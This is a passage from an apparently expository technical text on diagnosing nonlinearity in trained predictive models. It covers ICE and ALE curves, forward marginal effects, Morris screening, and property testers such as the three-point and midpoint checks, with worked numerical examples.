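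Under this approach, the importance of an input in a linear model doesn't depend on its correlation with other inputs. If f = x1 + x2 and the correlation is −0.9, the predictions have a variance of 0.2, but each input has an importance of 1. This suits a linearity check, which is about how f responds to each input, but it means the importances aren't shares of the variance in the predictions.

### Splitting the population

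If the ICE curves disagree, the investigator can look for groups of cases within which they agree. GADGET, the method by Herbinger and colleagues, does this with a procedure similar to growing a decision tree:

1. Choose the inputs whose curves should agree and the inputs that may define the groups. These can be the same inputs.
2. For every possible split, such as "x3 above 0", divide the cases into two groups and draw the centred ICE curves again within each group.
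3. At each value of the input, add up the squared distances between the individual curves and their group's average. Sum these over all values, both groups and all the chosen inputs.
4. Keep the split with the smallest total, and repeat within each group until the remaining disagreement is small or there are too many groups to interpret.

Herbinger and colleagues tested this on a target with a slope of 3 in x1 when x3 is positive and −3 otherwise, plus a separate effect of x3 and some noise. They trained a small neural network on 500 cases. The partial dependence curve for x1 was almost flat. GADGET split the cases at x3 = −0.003, close to the true boundary of 0, which removed 98.6% of the variation among the curves for x1. The network was nearly linear in x1 within each group.

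One split works so well here because the interaction is a switch between two slopes. In the three-input example, the slope in x1 is 2 + x3, so it changes gradually with x3. Splitting at x3 = 0 gives average slopes of 2.8 and 1.2 but removes only 64% of the disagreement, because x3 still varies within each half. Further splits help less and less, and a long list of groups would be a clumsy description of a simple product. If one split leaves a lot of disagreement, a plot of each case's slope against the splitting input is worth making. In this example, it would show a straight line.

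Once the curves within each group agree, the investigator can check their shape. If they are straight in every group, the model is linear in that input within each group, and its nonlinearity comes from interaction. If they bend, the model is curved in that input. In a model of bicycle rentals, for instance, GADGET separated working days from other days, and the effect of the hour differed between the two groups but was strongly curved in both.

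GADGET also works with ALE, where it compares the changes in prediction within each interval, and with SHAP dependence plots, which show each case's SHAP value against the input. Herbinger and colleagues repeated their simulation with x1 and x3 closely correlated. Many of the ICE curves then ran through regions without data, but the ALE version still chose x3 and split it at roughly the right value. They warn that with many inputs, the search can also pick up spurious interactions and give less stable groups.

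### Errors in the curves

A curve drawn from a sample of cases is an estimate. *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (Heiß, Bögel and colleagues, 2026) separates its error into four parts. Model bias and model variance come from training. The model may be systematically wrong about the world, and a different training set would have produced a different model. Estimation bias and estimation variance come from drawing the curve with a limited number of cases and intervals. Only these last two matter for finding the shape of one particular f, because f is fixed.

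Heiß and colleagues generated samples of 1,250 and 10,000 cases from three known functions. They trained boosted trees and spline-based models, in both well-tuned and deliberately overfitted versions. They drew the curves three ways: from the training cases, from a held-out 20% of the cases, and by cross-validation. For cross-validation, they trained five models, each on a different four fifths of the data, drew each model's curve from the remaining fifth, and averaged the five curves. They repeated each experiment 30 times and compared the results with the true curves.

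One might expect curves from the training data to be biased, especially for overfitted models. Heiß and colleagues found that this bias was negligible and that the number of cases mattered more. The following mean squared errors are for the effect of one input in well-tuned boosted trees with 1,250 cases:

| Cases used for the curve | Partial dependence | ALE |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0.281 | 0.016 |
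| Held-out 20% | 0.301 | 0.047 |
| Cross-validation | 0.295 | 0.032 |

The smaller held-out sample raised the error of ALE much more than that of partial dependence, because ALE had only 250 cases for about 100 intervals. With 10,000 cases, ALE's held-out error fell to 0.005.

Partial dependence had a higher error throughout, and almost all of that error was model bias. The true function was x1 + x2²/2 + x1·x2, and x1 and x2 were correlated at 0.9, so partial dependence averaged over many combinations that were rare or absent in the trees' training data. The two columns also measure error against different curves. The true partial dependence on x1 is a straight line with slope 1, while the true ALE curve is x1 + 0.45·x1², up to a constant. So ALE's lower error doesn't make it the better method for deciding whether the model is linear in x1.

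Cross-validation helped most with overfitted models. For the second input in the overfitted trees, it reduced the variance of the partial dependence curve from 0.23 to 0.13. Because it averages the curves of five different models, it is useful for learning about the world but not for checking a model already in use. To check such a model, the investigator can use any large sample of realistic inputs, including cases without known outcomes. The study covers only two types of model and a handful of inputs, so its results may not apply to much larger models.

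Sampling error can make an ALE curve wobble even when every ICE curve is straight. In the three-input example, the ICE curves for x1 are all straight, and so is the estimated partial dependence in every sample. Its slope is 2 plus the sample average of x3, which is typically off by 0.1 with 100 cases. The ALE curve for x1 uses different cases in each interval, so its slope varies by chance from one interval to the next. With 1,000 cases, the slope in an interval is typically off by 0.32 if there are 100 intervals of 10 cases each, and by 0.14 if there are 20 intervals. If x1 didn't interact with any other input, all the cases in an interval would give the same change and there would be no such error.

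The bootstrap can show how large these errors are. The investigator draws a new sample of the same size from the original cases, with replacement, and recalculates the curve. After several hundred repetitions, the middle 95% of the results at each value of the input form a confidence band. Chitu Okoli applies this to ALE in *Statistical Inference Using Machine Learning and Classical Techniques Based on Accumulated Local Effects* (2023), and recommends retraining the model on each new sample when the dataset is too small to set aside test data. The resulting band shows how the curve would vary across similar models. An outsider with query access can only resample the cases without retraining, which gives a band for the one fixed model.

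A straight line fitting inside the band is weak evidence that an effect is linear, because a small sample gives a wide band that almost any line fits inside. The investigator can instead calculate, for each bootstrap sample, the difference between the average slopes in the upper and lower halves of the range. If the middle 95% of these differences lies entirely within the tolerance, the sample supports the claim that the slope changes little between the halves. This check would miss a wave that repeats in both halves, so the investigator also needs to look at the curve.

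### Bends that come from binning and smoothing

Intervals that are too wide can hide a bend. Suppose f = sin(2πx) and the intervals begin and end at whole numbers. The prediction is 0 at both ends of every interval, so the ALE curve is flat. ICE and partial dependence curves are also flat if they are computed only at whole numbers.

Intervals with equal numbers of cases are widest where data are sparse, which is often where curvature matters most. With 1,000 standard normal cases and 20 intervals, the last interval runs from about 1.6 to 3.2. In a plot of x², a straight line joining the ends of this interval misses the curvature and is about 0.6 too high at the midpoint.

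Intervals that are too narrow can create bends even without sampling error. The earlier rent model's prediction jumps every 2 square metres, so its plot is a staircase with intervals of 1 square metre and a straight line with intervals of 10.

Smoothing has similar effects. A common way to estimate the average prediction at a given x is to average the predictions for all cases within a certain distance of it. Suppose f = x, the cases are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and the distance is 1. At x = 5, the average is correctly 5. At x = 0, there are no cases on the left, so the average is 0.5. The smoothed curve rises at half the correct rate between 0 and 1, and again between 9 and 10. The effect therefore looks S-shaped, although the model is a straight line.

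Heiß and colleagues mention RHALE, a method that chooses the intervals automatically to balance the errors from wide and narrow ones. A simpler precaution is to redraw the curve with, for example, 10, 20 and 50 intervals. A bend that stays in the same place and keeps its size is probably not caused by the choice of intervals. If the bend moves or disappears, the investigator can take a few real cases from that region and query the model at several closely spaced values around the bend.

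## Measuring nonlinearity for a particular change in a particular case

An ICE curve covers the whole range of an input, but investigators often want to know about one particular change. For example, they might ask how much a loan applicant's predicted chance of approval would rise if the applicant were ten years older, and whether the first five years would add as much as the last five. With query access, they can answer both questions using three predictions. Suppose a logistic regression gives the applicant a 12% chance of approval now, 27% with five more years and 50% with ten. The first five years add 15 percentage points and the last five add 23, so the predicted chance doesn't rise in a straight line with age.

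### Forward marginal effects and derivatives

Scholbeck and colleagues call the change in prediction over a chosen step a forward marginal effect. For a step of size h in the input xj, it is

f(x with xj raised by h) − f(x)

The applicant's forward marginal effect for ten years is 38 percentage points. A step can also change several inputs at once or switch a category, such as the type of heating.

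Economists and other researchers more often use the derivative, which is the slope of the prediction at the case's current value. They multiply the slope by the size of the change, which assumes that the slope stays constant. The applicant's slope is 2.1 percentage points per year, so this method gives a rise of 21 points over ten years, while the model's prediction rises by 38. The forward marginal effect avoids this error because it is the difference between the model's predictions before and after the change.

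Derivatives are uninformative for models built from decision trees. The earlier rent model's predictions change in jumps of 30 euros, so its derivative is zero for almost every flat. Estimating the derivative from a tiny step of 0.01 square metres doesn't help, because most flats get a slope of 0 and the few that cross a jump get 3,000 euros per square metre. A step of 10 square metres gives the useful answer, a rise of 150 euros.

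### The non-linearity measure

A forward marginal effect depends only on the two ends of the step. Scholbeck and colleagues give the example of a patient whose predicted diabetes risk rises by 5% over ten years, and ask whether five years would add 2.5%. To answer such questions, they compare the predictions along the step with the straight line that joins its two ends:

non-linearity measure = 1 − (mean squared distance of the prediction from the line) / (mean squared distance of the prediction from its own mean along the step)

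A value of 1 means that the predictions lie exactly on the line. At 0, the line describes the predictions no better than their mean does, and below 0 it describes them worse. The measure is like R², except that the line has to pass through the first and last predictions instead of being the best fit, so the measure has no lower limit.

For f = x² and a step from 0 to 1, the prediction at a fraction t of the way is t², and the line is at t. The mean of (t² − t)² is 1/5 − 1/2 + 1/3 = 1/30. The mean squared distance of t² from its own mean is 1/5 − 1/9 = 4/45. The measure is 1 − (1/30)/(4/45) = 0.625. Other steps along the same parabola give very different values:

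| Step in x | Change in x² | Largest gap between curve and line | Non-linearity measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| 1 to 2 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.956 |
| −1 to 1 | 0 | 1 | −5 |

The second derivative of x² is 2 everywhere, so the curvature is the same in every row. The first two steps also have the same gap, but the gap is small compared with a change of 3 and large compared with a change of 1. Because the measure is relative to how much the prediction changes over the step, it shows how well a straight line describes that change, not how curved the function is.

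The measure can be high even when the error is large enough to matter. Scholbeck and colleagues treat 0.9 as approximately linear, though they note that the threshold is debatable. On a parabola, a value of 0.9 allows a gap of about an eighth of the total change. For the diabetes patient, five years could then add anywhere from about 1.9% to 3.1%. It helps to also report the largest gap, in the units of the prediction, and compare it with the tolerance. The gap is still defined when the prediction doesn't change at all along the step, which makes the measure 0/0.

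The measure also works for steps that change several inputs at once, if the inputs all move in proportion. *fmeffects* (Löwe, Scholbeck and colleagues, 2023) lists this requirement as a limitation, because real changes may not be proportional. Interaction between inputs can also lower the value for a joint step. In the three-input example, f = 2·x1 + x2² + x1·x3, any step in x1 alone or x3 alone that changes the prediction scores 1. If x1 rises from 0 to 1 while x3 falls from 0 to −1, the prediction has changed by 2t − t² after a fraction t of the step, and the measure is 0.625.

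### Simulated tests

Scholbeck and colleagues first applied the measure to a known function of one input, equal to x below 0 and to 5·sin(2x) from 0 upwards, with steps of 2. Starting from x = −3, the prediction rises by 2 in a straight line, so half the step gives half the change. Starting from x = 1, the prediction falls by 5.9 over the whole step, but it has already fallen by 8.3 halfway through. The measure is about −0.6 here, which indicates strong nonlinearity.

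They then added noise to the data and trained a support vector machine, a flexible type of model, to predict the target. The model partly fitted the noise, so its predictions were nonlinear even where the true function was linear, and the measure detected this.

In another simulation, they either added a second input to the function or multiplied the function by it, and changed only x. They report that the second input affected the measure in both versions. Under their formula it shouldn't, because adding a constant moves the prediction, the line and the mean by the same amount, and multiplying by a nonzero constant scales both squared distances equally. The differences may therefore come from the numerical calculation. The formula also implies that changing only one input can't reveal an interaction, however strong it is.

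Their largest simulation used a standard test problem by Jerome Friedman:

y = 10·sin(π·x1·x2) + 20·(x3 − 0.5)² + 10·x4 + 5·x5

Scholbeck and colleagues trained a support vector machine on 1,000 cases without noise. There were ten inputs, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the last five had no effect. They then raised each input by 0.1. The average change in the prediction was 0.92 for x4 and 0.46 for x5, close to the true values of 1 and 0.5, and about zero for x6. The measure indicated strong linearity for x4 and x5.

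For x3, the measure indicated nonlinearity around 0.5 but strong linearity at low and high values, which Scholbeck and colleagues call a correct diagnosis. It is correct only in the sense that a line describes a short step at those low and high values well. The true effect of x3 is a parabola with the same curvature everywhere. For the true function, a step from 0.45 to 0.55 scores −5 and a step from 0 to 0.1 scores 0.995, because the parabola is steeper at the edge. These values would mislead an investigator who wants to know where a model is curved.

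### Averages within subgroups

Scholbeck and colleagues prefer averages within subgroups to a single average effect, and their analysis of 4,898 Portuguese white wines shows why. They trained a support vector machine to predict tasters' ratings, then raised each wine's pH by 0.3. The average change in the predicted rating was about zero. They then fitted a decision tree to the changes for individual wines, and it split the wines at 11.4% alcohol. The rise in pH increased the average predicted rating of the weaker wines by 0.12 and lowered that of the stronger ones by 0.39. The split was the same in all 500 repetitions on random subsets of the data. Decision trees are often unstable, so this is good evidence that the split is not an accident of the sample.

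Löwe and colleagues wrote the R package fmeffects, which calculates forward marginal effects, the non-linearity measure and subgroup averages for many types of trained model. They demonstrate it on a random forest that predicts daily bike rentals in Washington, D.C. Raising the temperature by 5 °C increased the predicted number of rentals by 307 on average. The average change was an increase of 728 on days up to about 16 °C and a decrease of 196 on warmer days.

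The input that defines the groups suggests the kind of nonlinearity. The wine model's groups are split by alcohol, which stayed fixed while pH changed, so the split suggests an interaction between the two. The bike model's groups are split by temperature, the input that changed, which suggests curvature. This inference can be wrong if inputs are correlated. Warm days are mostly summer days, so an interaction between temperature and season could produce a similar split.

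Even within the groups, the effects varied a lot. The standard deviation was 611 rentals across all days, and 437 and 355 in the two groups. The average of 728 is therefore a poor guide to the effect on any particular cool day. On one day at 8 °C, for example, the 5-degree rise added 2,699 rentals.

The non-linearity measure has no lower limit, so averaging it is riskier than averaging effects. When Löwe and colleagues raised the temperature by 5 °C and lowered humidity by 10 percentage points together, the measure averaged 0.36, and they conclude that a straight line describes the change badly on average. But nine days at 0.95 and one at −5 would give almost the same average. In the Friedman simulation, Scholbeck and colleagues set negative values to zero before averaging, which avoids this problem but hides how severe the worst cases are. The share of cases below a threshold is easier to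 interpret than the average.

### Second and mixed differences

The earlier comparison of two neighbouring steps measures curvature itself. Written as a formula, this second difference in xj is

f(xj + h) − 2·f(xj) + f(xj − h)

with all other inputs fixed. In the three-input example, the second differences are 0 for x1, 2h² for x2 and 0 for x3. The result for x2 is the same wherever the case lies, unlike the non-linearity measure.

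Half the absolute value of the second difference is the distance between the middle prediction and the straight line joining the outer two. For the applicant, the second difference is 50 − 2·27 + 12 = 8 percentage points, so the prediction at five years is 4 points below the line.

A second difference of 0 can also come from a curve. If a model predicts x³, for example, its predictions at −h, 0 and h are −h³, 0 and h³, which lie on a straight line. The second difference is therefore 0 for every step size h, but moving the middle point away from 0 makes it nonzero.

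The mixed difference isolates an interaction between two inputs. For steps of h in x1 and k in x3, it is

f(x1 + h, x3 + k) − f(x1 + h, x3) − f(x1, x3 + k) + f(x1, x3)

This is the forward marginal effect of the joint change minus the effects of the two separate changes. Any part of the prediction that depends on only one of the two inputs cancels out, whether or not it is curved. In the three-input example, only x1·x3 remains:

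(x1 + h)(x3 + k) − (x1 + h)·x3 − x1·(x3 + k) + x1·x3 = h·k

The mixed differences for the other two pairs are 0.

In the bike model, the average effects were 307.3 rentals for the higher temperature, 108.0 for the lower humidity and 413.6 for both together, so the mixed difference averages about −2 rentals a day. Löwe and colleagues conclude that the two changes have no additional interaction on average. Individual days could still have large mixed differences that cancel out, which the investigator can check by calculating the difference for each day.

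Computing all the second and mixed differences for one case with 20 inputs takes 231 queries: one for the case itself, 40 that move one input up or down, and 190 that raise two inputs at once. Repeating this for 1,000 cases would take 231,000 queries, so it often makes sense to find the important inputs first.

### Morris's elementary effects

Morris (1991), in *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments*, proposed an inexpensive way to do this for computer simulations with many inputs. It works as follows:

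1. Choose a random starting point and record the prediction.
2. Change one input by a fixed step and record the new prediction. The change in prediction divided by the step is the input's elementary effect, which is its average slope over that step.
3. From the new point, change the next input, and continue until every input has changed once.
4. Repeat from other random starting points. *The Uranie platform* (2018) gives 5 to 10 repetitions as usual.

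With 20 inputs, each repetition takes 21 queries, so ten take 210, compared with 22,000 in the earlier example for Sobol indices.

The investigator summarises each input's elementary effects by their average size and their standard deviation. Morris averaged the effects with their signs, so positive and negative ones could cancel out. *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020) credits Campolongo and colleagues with averaging the absolute values instead. For small steps in the three-input example, the results over the whole population are:

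| Input | Slope | Mean slope | Mean absolute slope | Standard deviation | Source of the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 2 + x3 | 2 | 2.02 | 1 | Interaction |
| x2 | 2·x2 | 0 | 1.60 | 2 | Curvature |
| x3 | x1 | 0 | 0.80 | 1 | Interaction |

In a linear model, every elementary effect of an input is the same, so their standard deviation is zero. A clearly positive standard deviation is therefore evidence of nonlinearity. Unlike correlation and partial dependence, the method also detects the effect of x3.

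However, *Design of Experiments for Screening* (2015) explains that Morris's statistics can't distinguish curvature, where an input's elementary effect varies with the input itself, from interaction, where it varies with another input. For example, the slope of x2²/2 with respect to x2 is x2, and the slope of x1·x3 with respect to x3 is x1. With standard normal inputs, both slopes have the same distribution, so their mean, mean absolute value and standard deviation are the same. *Application of Stochastic and Deterministic Techniques for Uncertainty Quantification and Sensitivity Analysis* (2019) reports that Morris acknowledged this limitation.

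Adding second and mixed differences to the design removes the ambiguity. Also querying the midpoint of every step gives a second difference for each step and raises the total for 20 inputs and ten repetitions from 210 queries to 410. Mixed differences require even more queries. *Application of sensitivity analysis in building energy simulations* (2012) combines Morris's method with a version for pairs of inputs. For a model with 12 inputs, it estimates that a full variance-based analysis would take at least 14,000 runs, about ten times as many as the version for pairs and 100 times as many as the original method.

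Researchers still use the method mainly for screening. *A Mathematical Model of Hematopoiesis during Systemic Infection* (2025) used it because its model of blood-cell production had too many inputs for Sobol indices. The paper notes that researchers often follow screening with a Sobol analysis of the remaining inputs.

Elementary effects depend on the units of the inputs. An effect per kilogram is 1,000 times as large as the same effect per gram, so comparing inputs requires a common scale. In *morris*, the documentation of an R function for the method, Pujol and Weber strongly recommend rescaling the inputs for this reason. One way to do this is to multiply each effect by its input's standard deviation.

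### Choosing the step size

The best step is usually a change that matters to the person asking. Scholbeck and colleagues suggest 1 kilogram instead of 1 gram for body weight, or 5 kilograms if a smaller change would have little physiological effect. If the input has no natural unit, they suggest one standard deviation. A large step is more likely to produce an unrealistic case and, like a wide ALE interval, can miss bends.

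If the model rounds its output, rounding error can hide the second difference when the step is too small. Predictions given to two decimal places can each be off by 0.005. The second difference counts the middle prediction twice, so its error can reach 4 × 0.005 = 0.02. For x2 in the three-input example, the true second difference is 2h². This is 2 when h = 1, so rounding hardly matters, but it is only 0.02 when h = 0.1, no larger than the possible error. Halving the step cuts the second difference to a quarter but doesn't reduce the possible rounding error. Rounding can also make a straight line look curved. Predictions of 0.104, 0.108 and 0.112 lie on a straight line, but they round to 0.10, 0.11 and 0.11.

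Random variation in a model's answers has a similar effect. If repeated answers to the same input have a standard deviation of s, a second difference has a standard deviation of about 2.4·s and a mixed difference has one of 2·s. Averaging 100 answers at each point divides both standard deviations by 10.

For step functions, a small step exaggerates the spread of slopes. In the rent model, a step of 0.1 square metres crosses a jump for 5% of flats. These flats have a slope of 300 euros per square metre and the others have 0, so the mean is 15 and the standard deviation is 65. With a step of 10 square metres, the step crosses five jumps for every flat, so every slope is 15 and the standard deviation is 0. Morris's method would indicate strong nonlinearity with the smaller step and none with the larger one.

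The non-linearity measure also depends on how many jumps the step crosses. If the rent model's jumps are at 51, 53, 55 square metres and so on, a step from 50 to 52 scores 0.67 and a step from 50 to 60 scores 0.96. A step with a single jump near one end scores much lower, for example −1.7 if the jump comes a tenth of the way along.

The investigator can find out what kind of bend is present by halving the step around the same middle point:

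| Shape near the case | Example | Second difference when the step halves |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth curve | x² | Falls to a quarter |
| Kink between two straight pieces | 0 below x = 0, x above | Falls to half |
| Jump | 0 below x = 0, 1 from there upwards | Stays the same |

The last two rows assume that the kink or jump is at the middle point. If it is elsewhere, the second difference drops to 0 once the step is too small for the outer points to lie on either side of it. Many neural networks consist of straight pieces joined at kinks, so very small steps make them look linear almost everywhere, just as they make a decision tree look flat. Calculating the differences for several step sizes, from the smallest change that matters to the largest realistic one, shows whether the conclusion depends on the step size.

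## Testing linearity with chosen queries and a guaranteed error rate

Second and mixed differences show whether a model is nonlinear near a particular case, but not how many cases an investigator has to check before drawing a conclusion about the whole model. Property testing, a branch of theoretical computer science, deals with this question. A property tester queries a function at random inputs and decides whether it has a given property or is far from every function that has it. The tests for linear threshold rules mentioned earlier are property testers.

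As in those tests, ε is a share of cases. A function is "ε-far" from linear if it differs from every linear function on more than that share. The tester must accept linear functions and reject ε-far functions, each with a probability of at least 2/3. It may give either answer for a function that isn't linear but differs from some linear function on at most a share ε of cases.

Repeating a test raises its probability of a correct answer above 2/3. The exact testers described below never reject a linear function, so one rejection proves that the function is not linear. If a tester misses an ε-far function a third of the time, the probability that three independent runs all miss it is 1/27, or about 4%.

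### The three-point test

The oldest test for linearity comes from Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld, who wanted to check computer programs by comparing their outputs on related random inputs. It draws two random inputs, x and y, and checks whether

f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y)

Arora, Kelman and Meir (2024), in *On Optimal Testing of Linearity*, explain that if a function is ε-far from linear, the equation fails for a share of pairs at least proportional to ε. The number of queries therefore only has to grow in proportion to 1/ε, and no tester can improve on that rate.

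Property testers call a function "additive" if it always satisfies this equation. This is a much stronger condition than being a sum of separate curves, one per input. Some nonlinear functions also satisfy the equation, but they are all unbounded on every interval, which no practical model is.

The equation needs two adjustments for a predictive model. If a model predicts a rent of 500 euros plus 15 per square metre, f(x) + f(y) includes the 500 twice and f(x + y) includes it once, so this linear model fails for every pair. Subtracting f(0) from every prediction fixes this. Adding inputs can also give meaningless values, such as a construction year of 3980 from two flats built in 1990. Measuring each input as a difference from a typical flat helps, and f(0) is then the prediction for that flat.

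The three-input example, f = 2·x1 + x2² + x1·x3, already has f(0) = 0. The predictions for x = (1, 1, 0) and y = (0, 1, 1) are 3 and 1, which add up to 4, but the prediction for x + y = (1, 2, 1) is 7. Curvature in x2 contributes 2 of the difference of 3, and the interaction between x1 and x3 contributes 1.

### A tester for numerical inputs

The original proof relies on every input being equally likely, so that adding a fixed y to a random x gives another equally random input. Inputs that can be any real number can't all be equally likely. For example, if x follows a normal distribution, adding y shifts the distribution. *Distribution-Free Testing of Linear Functions on ℝⁿ* (Fleming and Yoshida, 2019) solves this problem with a two-stage tester.

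The first stage repeatedly draws three inputs x, y and z from a standard normal distribution and rejects the function if any of these equations fails:

- f(−x) = −f(x)
- f(x − y) = f(x) − f(y)
- f((x − y)/√2) = f((x − z)/√2) + f((z − y)/√2)

Dividing by √2 gives the differences the same distribution as x itself. (Fleming and Yoshida divide by 2, which later papers correct.)

The second stage compares f with a "self-corrected" function g, which estimates what each prediction would be if f were linear. The value of g at a case p comes from a vote:

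1. Divide p by a whole number k that is large enough to bring it within 1/50 of the origin.
2. For a random standard normal x, calculate k·(f(p/k − x) + f(x)).
3. Take the value that most choices of x give.

Suppose f(x) = 3x, except that f is 0 between 1 and 1.1. At p = 1.05, f gives 0. Here k is 53, so p/k is about 0.02. For about 95% of random x, neither x nor p/k − x falls in the faulty interval, so the vote gives 53 · 3 · (1.05/53) = 3.15, the correct value for the line. The difference between 0 and 3.15 reveals the fault. Dividing by k makes p/k so small that p/k − x has almost the same distribution as x, which avoids the problem with shifted distributions.

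Fleming and Yoshida prove that g satisfies the three-point equation everywhere unless the first stage is very likely to reject f. When g does satisfy it, an f that is ε-far from linear must differ from g on more than a share ε of cases, so comparing the two on enough random cases will probably find a difference.

Their tester uses several random values of x for each case to make nearly every vote correct, so it needs a number of queries proportional to (1/ε)·log(1/ε). Arora, Kelman and Meir show that one random x per case is enough. The tester only needs one case where f differs from g and the single vote is correct, so wrong votes in other cases do no harm. Each case meets this condition with probability at least ε/2. With 4/ε cases, the chance that none of them does is at most about 13%, and the number of queries is proportional to 1/ε.

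For ε = 5%, the second stage uses 80 cases with three queries each, or 240 queries. The first stage adds a fixed number of queries, which "proportional to 1/ε" leaves out. Fleming and Yoshida's proof requires each equation to hold in at least 99% of rounds, and detecting a failure rate above 1% with 90% probability takes 230 rounds. At seven queries per round, the first stage takes about 1,600 queries.

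Neither number depends on how many inputs the model has, because the tester never estimates their weights. Finding the weights of a linear model with 150,000 pixel values would take more than 150,000 queries, while the tester needs fewer than 2,000. With only 20 inputs, however, the investigator can use 21 queries to work out the only linear equation the model could be following, then compare that equation's predictions with the model's for a few dozen random cases.

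The tester works for any reference distribution from which the investigator can draw cases, even if its shape is unknown. However, only the cases p come from that distribution. The other queries use standard normal inputs, which can include unrealistic combinations such as a one-room flat of 150 square metres. The tester may therefore reject a model that is linear for every realistic flat. This doesn't violate its guarantee of acceptance, which covers only functions that are linear everywhere.

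### Chosen queries and logged data

Someone with only logged data can't choose x + y after seeing x and y. Fleming and Yoshida prove that any tester limited to random cases needs a number of cases at least proportional to the number of inputs, n, even if the inputs are independent standard normals.

With two inputs, any three predictions fit a plane if their input points don't lie on a line, so at least one more prediction is needed to detect nonlinearity. If the fourth prediction is off that plane, the model isn't linear. In general, a linear function with an intercept can match any n + 1 predictions from a model with n inputs, provided that the input points are affinely independent. Under that condition, a log of 500 predictions from a model with 1,000 inputs is compatible with linearity whatever the predictions are.

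Logged data quickly become useful once there are more than n + 1 cases. Arora, Kelman and Meir describe a tester by Oded Goldreich and Dana Ron for yes/no inputs. It uses some of the cases to determine the only possible linear function and the rest to check it. The total number of cases is proportional to n + 1/ε. The same idea works for numerical inputs if the predictions are exact. For a rent model with 20 inputs, 21 cases determine the equation and 59 more can check it, so needing more than n + 1 cases is hardly a problem. For a model with thousands of inputs, that requirement can rule out the test.

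Logged data also have an advantage if the model's owner might interfere with the test. An owner who has seen the queries x and y can guess that x + y comes next and prepare a consistent answer. Arora, Kelman and Meir study this interference for yes/no inputs, letting an adversary alter t of the function's values after each query. The three-point test then needs at least about t queries. A tester that uses only random cases can tolerate far more interference, because they are much harder to anticipate. The tester can also defend against interference by querying many random points and then the sum of a randomly chosen half of them, because the owner can't tell which half will be chosen.

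### Why exact tests are too strict

An exact tester treats any difference from a linear function, however small, as a failure, so it can reject a linear model just because the model rounds its predictions.

Fleming and Yoshida use an extreme version of this in their proof about logged data. They add a random number to a linear function at every input and show that the result is at least 1/3-far from linear, however tiny the numbers are. Conversely, a model that departs from linearity by 1,000 euros for 1% of flats counts as closer to linear than one that departs by a cent for all of them.

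*Low Degree Testing over the Reals* (Arora, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2022) instead uses two tolerances, a small α and a larger β. Its approximate tester must accept f if some linear function stays within α of f everywhere, and must reject f if every linear function differs from f by more than β in more than a share ε of cases. The tester allows each equation in the first stage to be off by 3α, because each involves up to three predictions. It also replaces the majority vote with a median, since inexact predictions rarely give the same value twice.

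This tester allows for rounding errors but is of little use with practical tolerances, because its guarantee requires β to be far larger than α. The paper sets β to 21,015·R·n^1.5·α, where R is the radius of a ball around the origin that contains almost all the cases. For ten independent standard normal inputs, R is about 6.3 and β is about 4.2 million times α.

| Error the tester must accept (α) | Error it must reject (β) |
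|---|---|
| 0.0000000001 euros | 0.0004 euros |
| 0.005 euros (rounding to cents) | 21,000 euros |
| 20 euros | 84 million euros |

Part of this gap comes from the self-corrected function. At a distance of 6.3 from the origin, k is 317, so a small error in the two predictions becomes 317 times as large. The tester's first stage can detect departures much smaller than β, but the guarantee doesn't cover them.

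The same paper gives a test for whether a function is a polynomial of at most a given degree. For degree 1, a constant plus a weighted sum, the test checks whether f(p) − 2·f(p + q) + f(p + 2q) is zero for random p and q. This is a second difference in which all the inputs move at once, and it needs no correction for the intercept. For degree 2, the expression is f(p) − 3·f(p + q) + 3·f(p + 2q) − f(p + 3q). It is always zero for the three-input example, so an investigator who has rejected linearity could use it to check whether squares and products of two inputs are enough to describe the model.

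In *Testing Sparse Functions over the Reals*, Arora, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) measure distance differently. They call a function far from linear if its average absolute difference from every linear function is at least ε, so a one-cent error everywhere counts as a distance of one cent. They also test whether the model is a weighted sum of at most k of its n inputs. Apart from smaller factors, the number of queries this takes grows like k·log k + 1/ε, whatever the value of n, and they prove that it must grow at least in proportion to k. This test could help check whether a model with thousands of inputs uses only ten.

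The guarantee holds only if the inputs are independent standard normals and the predictions are bounded over the region where most inputs lie. Without that bound, a model could have huge values in a region too small for any reasonable number of queries to find, and these values would dominate the average. The predictions must also be extremely precise, with an error no larger than roughly the smallest nonzero effect of a single input divided by (n·k)². For 1,000 inputs, k = 10 and a smallest effect of 15 euros, that limit is on the order of 0.00000015 euros. Rounding to cents causes much larger errors, so the guarantee does not cover a model that does this.

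### The midpoint check

A simpler check is usually more practical. It uses the fact that a linear model's prediction halfway between two inputs is the average of its predictions for them:

1. Draw two cases, a and b, independently from the reference distribution.
2. Query the model at a, at b and at their midpoint, (a + b)/2.
3. Subtract the average of the predictions for a and b from the prediction at the midpoint. The result is the gap.
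4. Repeat with new pairs and count the gaps that exceed the tolerance, which the investigator has set in advance.

In the three-input example, a = (1, 1, 0) and b = (0, −1, 2) have predictions of 3 and 1, with an average of 2. The prediction at the midpoint, (0.5, 0, 1), is 1.5, so the gap is −0.5. For any pair in this example, the gap is

−[(a2 − b2)² + (a1 − b1)·(a3 − b3)] / 4

The gap averages −0.5 over random pairs. This average comes entirely from the curvature in x2, because the interaction raises the gap for some pairs and lowers it for others, and these effects cancel out. A mean gap of zero is therefore weak evidence of linearity. Positive and negative gaps don't cancel out in the root-mean-square gap, which is 1 here. The standard deviation of the predictions is 2.65, so the departure from linearity is substantial.

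If none of 59 random pairs has a gap above the tolerance, the investigator can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of all pairs do. If the true share were 5% or more, the chance of seeing no such gap would be at most 0.95^59, or 4.8%. Testing 59 pairs takes 177 queries, however many inputs the model has. Lowering the limit from 5% to 1% takes 299 pairs. Allowing one gap above the tolerance takes 93 pairs at the 5% limit, and the investigator has to decide to allow it before starting. The pairs must be independent, so 59 pairs require 118 separately drawn cases.

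The result describes pairs of cases and doesn't measure how far the model is from a particular line. A gap above 40 euros proves that no linear function stays within 20 euros of the model everywhere, because with such a function the midpoint and the average could each be off by at most 20. Small gaps don't guarantee an equally small error for a linear surrogate. In the three-input example, the root-mean-square gap is 1, but the best linear surrogate has a typical error of 1.73. The check can also miss small groups. If the model treats a group containing 1% of cases differently, there is a 31% chance that none of the 118 cases comes from it.

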